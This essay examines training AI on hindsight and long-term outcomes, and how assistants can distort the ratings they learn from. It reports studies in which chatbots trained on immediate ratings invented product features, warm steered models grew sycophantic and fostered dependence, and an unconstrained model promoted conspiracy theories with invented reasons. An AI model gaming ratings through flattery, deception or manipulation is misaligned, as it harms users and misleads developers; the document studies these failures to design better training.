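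The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the world model's predictions don't depend on the chatbot's claims, even if those predictions are wrong. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing their large world model with the small model they were training. Under PPO, ordinary training on immediate ratings gave customers an average utility of −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hindsight training raised it to 0.18 with the large world model and to 0.12 with the small one. The protection against exaggeration is incomplete because the rater reads both the conversation and the outcome, and could still give some credit for charm.

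### The study with 200 participants

In the main human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

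| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found them about equally good. But one left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing (scored as zero).

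Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate ratings. People can judge advice reasonably well when the adviser is honest. Training on their immediate ratings seems to have taught the second chatbot to satisfy them in ways that didn't depend on helping them, such as inventing features.

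The researchers had assigned the requirement, so the participants' tastes had no reason to change between the two ratings. Buyers learned only the outcome, which replaced their mistaken probability in the expected utility formula and left the value of 8K unchanged. Division aims to do the same by taking evaluations from people and facts from the best predictor, but hindsight does it without anyone having to estimate what the rater believed. The study is therefore good evidence that false beliefs distort immediate ratings and that facts can correct those ratings.

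This is much weaker evidence that AI should learn from people's experience of their own lives, because nobody watched the television. A real buyer might find that 4K looks fine from her sofa, or that the screen is so large it gives her a headache. She would learn about her own tastes, which she could not do from a message stating whether the product meets her requirement.

### Where simulated hindsight falls short

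The measure of true utility considers only price and whether the product meets the customer's requirement. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1. One that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who chose set A over set C would score 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. Leaving without buying scores 0, so a chatbot that dissuaded every customer from buying would have scored higher than ordinary RLHF did in the study, even if some customers badly needed a television. Customers who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so they could not learn what they had missed.

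Liang and colleagues report a failure that can occur when people see only the outcome of the option they chose. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and was satisfied because it had adjustable racks, never learning that she could have saved $180. Oracle hindsight, which includes information about the other options, would expose the omission. People rarely have that information in real life, since someone who takes one job, for example, never finds out what the other would have been like.

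The raters in training were also simulated, using a language model. To check the simulation, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all ten, and it made the same purchasing decisions as people 95% of the time. These results support using simulated raters for shopping with a stated requirement, where most people would reach the same verdict. They provide little evidence about whether a language model could predict how a particular woman will feel about a divorce, and the models that researchers tested on life satisfaction did worse than ordinary regression.

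The method also has a problem with time. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees more of what follows. If γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and the rater sees N periods ahead, the outcomes she hasn't seen can change the comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that a single period can be. The share of the possible difference that remains unseen is thus γᴺ⁺¹. With monthly periods and a γ of 0.9, a year of hindsight (N = 12) leaves about 25% unseen. With a γ of 0.99, which suits a decision about a career or a marriage, it leaves 88%. The proof also assumes that raters tend to judge correctly what they have seen. People who look back on real experiences often neglect how long they lasted, so even a full view of the outcome would not make their ratings ideal.

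Luck is another difficulty. Even if nine in ten people do well after taking some advice, the tenth may give it a terrible rating. Simulation handles this fairly easily because the world model can produce many outcomes for the same advice. With real outcomes, developers need ratings from many people in similar situations to tell bad advice from bad luck.

### Training on later consequences

Some newer methods train AI on real consequences, but mostly on ones that appear soon after the response. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) on whatever follows each response, such as the user's next message or a software tool's output. Another model reads what followed and writes a hint about how the response could have been better. The agent can learn from a user who replies that a file is in the wrong format, but not from one who leaves satisfied and discovers the mistake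 a month later.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes going further by training AI on purchases, returns, edits and cancellations. These actions "carry no courtesy", so when a customer politely thanks the system but buys nothing, the lack of a purchase is still a useful signal. A return, unlike an ordinary click, comes after the customer has tried the product. But people keep things they regret buying because returning them is a nuisance, and it is not yet known whether such training works over long periods.

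Training an agent also requires working out which of its many actions led to a result. *RELACE* (2026) and *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both score a recorded action twice, first using only the information the agent had at the time, then adding what happened afterwards. For example, when an agent looking for an apple takes one from a cabinet, the second scoring includes the message that it has picked up the apple. This hindsight concerns whether the task succeeded, and no person judges whether the result was worth having.

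Pinterest has trained a recommender on longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports statistically significant gains in live tests on measures such as successful sessions, time spent and the number of people active each day, week and month. These results show that a large company can train on delayed signals, but the signals are still engagement, so they don't measure whether people were glad they had spent the time.

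Simulated users are a cheaper substitute for real people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulated users assessed every response in the first person, and assistants trained on those assessments did better on a benchmark than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that using such ratings to predict long-term outcomes requires two assumptions: that the simulated response can stand in for a real person's immediate response, and that the immediate response can stand in for the long-term outcome. If the first pair correlates at 0.8 and the second at 0.5, and the simulated response is related to the long-term outcome only through the immediate response, then the simulated response and the long-term outcome correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

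### Asking people again after six months

The most direct approach is to ask real users later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. They suggest following up with volunteers days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate models and later, if the measures prove valid, to train them.

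Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Over several weeks, such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, but developers can't detect this by rating a single answer. The paper describes three ways to train for long-term outcomes, in order of cost. Developers could reward features of a response that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. They could train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Or they could compare whole series of conversations by whether people ended up with more clarity or more regret.

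Some arithmetic shows why evaluation should come first. Suppose that one version of an assistant raises people's life satisfaction after six months by 0.2 points more than another, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a company would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.2² ≈ 1,570

people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find them, though it would have to worry that those who had fared worst might not reply. But the answer would only show which version was better. It would not show which of the hundreds of responses each person received had made the difference, and training needs that information.

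Follow-ups can also be intrusive, since a company has to keep a record of a user's divorce to ask later how it turned out. Anderson and colleagues answer that engagement measures already affect people's lives without anyone checking the results, and that companies should collect only what they need from people who agree to it. Critics may worry that an assistant trained for well-being would impose its makers' idea of a good life. Asking users for their own verdicts reduces this danger, but only if they can say what they wanted from the advice. A woman's move to a harder, lonelier job would count as a failure on a general well-being score, even if she believed in the job and would take it again.

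OpenAI's more recent accounts emphasize other methods. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a September 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, describes two main classes of alignment training in current use. In one, a grader, usually another AI, checks whether a model's actions fit a preference model or a written set of principles. In the other, developers try to make the model generalize from well-chosen parts of the text it learned from. The essay does not mention asking users later how things turned out. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI新论文* (2026), OpenAI researchers also replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations meant to teach beneficial traits, including not neglecting long-term risks to satisfy a user's immediate wishes.

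A grader that applies the principles is less swayed by flattery than a user who has just heard her business plan praised. But if it scores advice before anyone has followed it, its scores are still predictions. Developers could check those predictions by asking a sample of users six months later how the advice turned out and comparing their answers with the scores.

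## How AI systems change the judgments they learn from

A rating given six months after an AI system's advice is a good check on the advice only if using the system during those months has not distorted the person's judgment. Suppose the resident's assistant finds her an apartment near work and then chats with her every evening. She rated her life 5 out of 10 before the move, and she rates it 8 when the assistant asks again six months later.

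### Three ways to raise a rating

The assistant may have improved her life, since she now drives for ten minutes instead of an hour. It may have changed her, so that she minds traffic less or expects less from her evenings. Or it may have changed only her answer, because she has grown fond of the assistant and doesn't want to disappoint it. Her rating can be written as

R = h(u(x, b, θ))

Here x is her circumstances, b is what she believes about them and θ is what she cares about. The function u gives how good her life seems to her, and h turns that into the number she gives as her answer. An AI system can improve her life by changing x, change her by altering b or θ, or change only her answer by altering h. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) likewise treats a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences as things an AI system's actions can change.

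A system trained to raise R gets the same reward for those three points however it produces them. Training strengthens whatever raised the rating, so the system can learn misleading ways to raise it without any intention to deceive. The easiest method is unlikely to be the best one for her. A compliment just before the question takes one sentence, while shortening her commute takes weeks of searching and a new lease.

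Changing a person isn't always wrong. A friend who persuades the resident to join a choir changes what she cares about, and she may be grateful. Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and that a developer who checks only whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied can't tell whether the system respected those preferences or shaped them.

Under a cautious rule from the AI researcher Micah Carroll and his colleagues, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, both by the person's present preferences and by any others they might develop. Suppose an AI assistant could get a woman who hates exercise to take up running. This is worth −1 by her present preferences but +5 by the preferences she would develop. The rule forbids it because, by her present preferences, it is worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing always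 passes the test, and in practice it would often be the only option that does.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the desire to seek it or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps scrolling through a feed they no longer enjoy. Liking is close to experienced utility, while wanting helps drive the choices from which economists infer decision utility. A system that learns from clicks or return visits therefore learns mostly about wanting.

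Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI can make people's liking and wanting diverge. They ran two randomized trials in Britain. In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults talked to it once and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

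The researchers made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity at different strengths. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend would. The coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version and to a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

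After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

People never found the warm versions more helpful, and that judgment stayed stable all month.

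Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the AI. Their weekly ratings of how sad they were that their conversations had finished rose in all groups, and faster with the warm versions, even though their sense that the AI understood them was falling. People who had used the warm versions also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classified 45% of individuals as liking and wanting the AI more over time, and 23% as wanting it more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would fall into the second group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

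Using a warm version for four weeks did not discernibly improve people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to the warm versions, but this benefit faded over the month.

The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. The trial measured sadness with a single question, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Being sad that something is over is also not quite the same as craving it. Because the participants were paid to keep talking, the trial can't show how many would have come back on their own or stopped when the novelty wore off.

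The results for liking are still a problem for training on ratings of single conversations. These ratings correctly showed that people found the warm versions more engaging, which was still true after twenty sessions, but they made the advantage look almost three times as large. The exaggeration matters because the steering that made the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic in tests. If a developer subtracted 6 points for the extra flattery, the warm version would come out 5 points ahead on ratings of the first conversation but 2 points behind on ratings of the twentieth.

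Waiting a month helps only if the developer then asks the right question. Asking "How engaging was today's conversation?" would reveal the decline. Asking "Would you be sad to lose this assistant?" or counting how often people return would make the same month look like a success. A developer who asks the resident whether she wants to keep her assistant could therefore reward it for making her dependent.

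### Happy with a false belief

A study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence of how people rate conversations that may have harmed them. It used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might lead users to believe something false, let it make their moral judgments, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

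The researchers then applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In some, the transcript suggested that the harm had happened. Among these, users who had adopted false beliefs, for example that the police were coordinating to watch them, gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while users who had acted against their own values gave one much less often. In a typical case of the second kind, a user sent a partner a message that Claude had written and then felt that "it wasn't me".

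This looks like good support for giving more weight to people's judgments about their own lives. People seem to notice when they have betrayed their own values, and their ratings fall, but their ratings stay high when they have acquired a false belief about the world because they don't notice that they have. If so, an AI system could learn from a thumbs-down on a breakup message but should ignore a thumbs-up on a theory about the police.

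But the classifiers identified people who had acted against their values partly by their expressions of regret. Naturally, people who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Some invented numbers show how misleading this could be. Suppose 1,000 users send messages that go against their values:

| | Users | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Express regret in the conversation | 200 | 20% |
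| Say nothing, or never notice | 800 | 75% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 64% |

If 65% of all conversations get a thumbs-up, these users are almost exactly average. A researcher who can find only the 200 would conclude that people strongly dislike acting against their values.

The selection probably works the other way for false beliefs. One sign that a user had adopted such a belief was a remark like "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would also write. Someone who was misled but never said so, or who discovered the error a week later, would be missing from the data.

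The asymmetry disappears in a fairer comparison, which uses all the conversations that the classifiers flagged as risky, whether or not anyone expressed regret. Users gave above-average ratings to all three kinds, including those in which they handed over decisions about their own lives. Many of these users may have come to no harm, and some may have been right to want help. Still, Sharma and colleagues provide little evidence that a rating protects people's values better than it protects their beliefs.

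These ratings may not carry over directly to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues also used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Choosing by its scores made harmful responses neither much more nor much less common. A reward model trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness evidently rates such responses less favorably than users do.

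In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. In a study of 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Yet people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against it), and found it more informative and more collaborative.

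This is much better evidence that people's ratings don't detect false beliefs. Part of the difference may come from participants being agreed with, because they had chosen theories they found at least somewhat plausible. But Costello and colleagues tested only beliefs about the world. To test the rest of the argument, researchers could record people's values, randomly assign some people to an assistant that drafts messages against their values, and see whether their ratings fall. The messages would have to be harmless, so they might not matter enough for anyone to regret them.

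### Opinions that move in one conversation

AI systems can also change the political opinions they might later learn from. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

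| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert result is reassuring about everyday use, though it may reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot more than how well they resist its influence. The open result seems to suggest that people barely had an opinion to begin with. If a single conversation can move support by 21 points, that could be a reason to class the original answers as non-attitudes and discard them.

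A real opinion can change a lot when the facts behind it change. Learning the true odds would turn the resident against the road scheme in one conversation, even though she would mind driving just as much as before. It would be a worse sign if her vote stayed the same whatever anyone told her about traffic.

Several experiments suggest that AI persuades people largely by giving them information. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied what an AI could do when it talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by about 12 points even when the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied facts and counterarguments. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but removing the evidence and counterarguments did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters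 mainly by producing more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The effects can also last and sometimes change what people do. In one study reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the change in people's political views remained a month after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. People who had answered at random would have had little reason to keep the new view or give money.

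*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is sound, but people can't always tell which one they are getting. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories also gave reasons, many of them invented. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting the theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, but left it almost as good at debunking them. People were responding to reasons in both cases, so they really held the resulting opinions, even those based on false claims.

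An AI system should therefore still take account of an opinion that can change, but find out what changed it. It also shouldn't treat the new opinion as independent evidence. If an assistant talks the resident out of supporting the road and then learns from a survey that records her opposition, it is learning partly from its own arguments. Waiting a month to survey her wouldn't remove the influence if two fifths of it lasts that long.

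None of these experiments shows that judgments about one's own life are harder to move than opinions about policy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version of the AI changed both kinds of judgment. It raised people's wish for AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9.

### The experience machine

Some of the people who came away from Claude with a false belief were presumably happier for it. Philosophers have long asked whether that kind of happiness makes a person's life go better. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank would have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do things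 and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were. If they are right to refuse, a good life requires more than good experiences.

Most people do refuse to plug in. When the philosopher Dan Weijers gave students a version of the case, 84% said they would not. But they may have been protecting the life they already had. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. If their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% would stay. If they knew nothing about their real life, 46% would stay, and if they were really a rich artist in Monaco, about half would. So contact with reality mattered less to many of them than Nozick expected. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, which removes most of the preference for a familiar life.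 The answers divided almost evenly.

These surveys measure what people say about a strange case they have never faced, so they can't settle whether hedonism is true. They do suggest that people disagree, which is another reason for an AI system not to apply hedonism to everyone.

The experience machine is also less harmful than real deception because its illusion never ends. Some of the Claude users acted on their false beliefs by ending relationships or spending money, and people who do that usually find out what they have lost. Nobody asked these users whether they would accept a comforting falsehood, and even someone who would choose the machine could object to being put in it without being told.

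Suppose the resident enjoys her evening chats because she believes the assistant misses her when she is out. "I'm happy with my new friend" is a judgment about her own life, and she is the best judge of how the evenings feel. But that judgment rests on a belief about the assistant that may well be false. An honest assistant would not encourage the belief. If she already holds it, the assistant can explain what kind of thing it is and see whether she still values the evenings. Many people enjoy novels while knowing that the characters don't exist, and she may feel the same way about the chats.

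### Finding out what changed

Researchers can supplement ratings with measures that an AI system can't easily influence except by changing the person's life. One is the length of the resident's commute, which an assistant can't shorten by flattering her. Other people's reports of how she is doing are also harder for the assistant to affect than her own.

At the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Because saying goodbye took extra time, it is harder to dismiss as careless than a rating on a scale. However, the AI influenced this choice too, which made it a useful sign of attachment but would make it a very poor training target.

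Even the length of a commute can mislead if a system trains on it, because the assistant could shorten the resident's commute by moving her next door to her office and away from everyone she knows. Developers should therefore keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking. If the ratings that a system trains on keep rising while her sleep, savings and time with friends stay flat, the ratings are probably rising for some reason other than an improvement in her life.

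Comparison groups help to separate the system's effects from everything else. Kirk and colleagues' trials ran from April to June, when longer days may have cheered people up whatever they were doing. Suppose users' average life satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 7.0 over such a period, and that of similar people without the assistant rises from 6.0 to 6.8. The assistant's effect is then

(7.0 − 6.0) − (6.8 − 6.0) = 0.2

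which is a fifth of what users alone would suggest. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial before the 2018 US elections that randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. They reported greater well-being without it, which no survey of continuing users could have shown.

The choice of comparison group can also change what a result means. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, but they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better. This is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

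If people who use an AI assistant rate their lives higher than people who don't, their lives may have improved, or they may only be using the rating scale differently. To help tell which, researchers could give both groups a vignette describing an imaginary person's life and ask them to rate it at the start and end of a six-month period. If users' ratings of that life also rise and the comparison group's don't, users have probably changed how they use the scale.

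The remaining safeguard is to collect ratings and standards before people use the system. The resident could say in advance that the move will be a success if she sees her friends twice a week and stops dreading Mondays. Six months later, she can judge it by those standards as well as by her new ones. In a simple case, the measures together would tell the three explanations of her 8 apart:

| What the assistant changed | Her commute and social life | Success by her earlier standards | Her rating of an unrelated imaginary life |
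|---|---|---|---|
| Her life | Better | Yes | Same |
| What she cares about | Same | No | Same |
| Only her answers | Same | No | Higher |

Real cases will often mix these, and a change in what she cares about could affect how she rates imaginary lives as well.

The resident's earlier standards shouldn't be decisive, because she may have learned something since. Perhaps she now sees her friends once a week and has discovered that she loves living alone. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system's influence should be acceptable only if the person would endorse it afterwards, by her preferences at that time. But an assistant could produce that endorsement by reshaping her preferences, so they also propose limits on how far a system may shift what people want and believe. When the resident's earlier and later standards conflict, she should see both, and preferably discuss them with someone other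 than the assistant.

These safeguards will become harder to use as AI spreads. A third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, so their "before" ratings came after they had started using AI this way. Fewer people will be available for a comparison group, and those who avoid AI may be unusual in other ways. Developers can still randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant, as that trial did. But if all the versions encourage dependence equally, comparing them won't reveal that effect.
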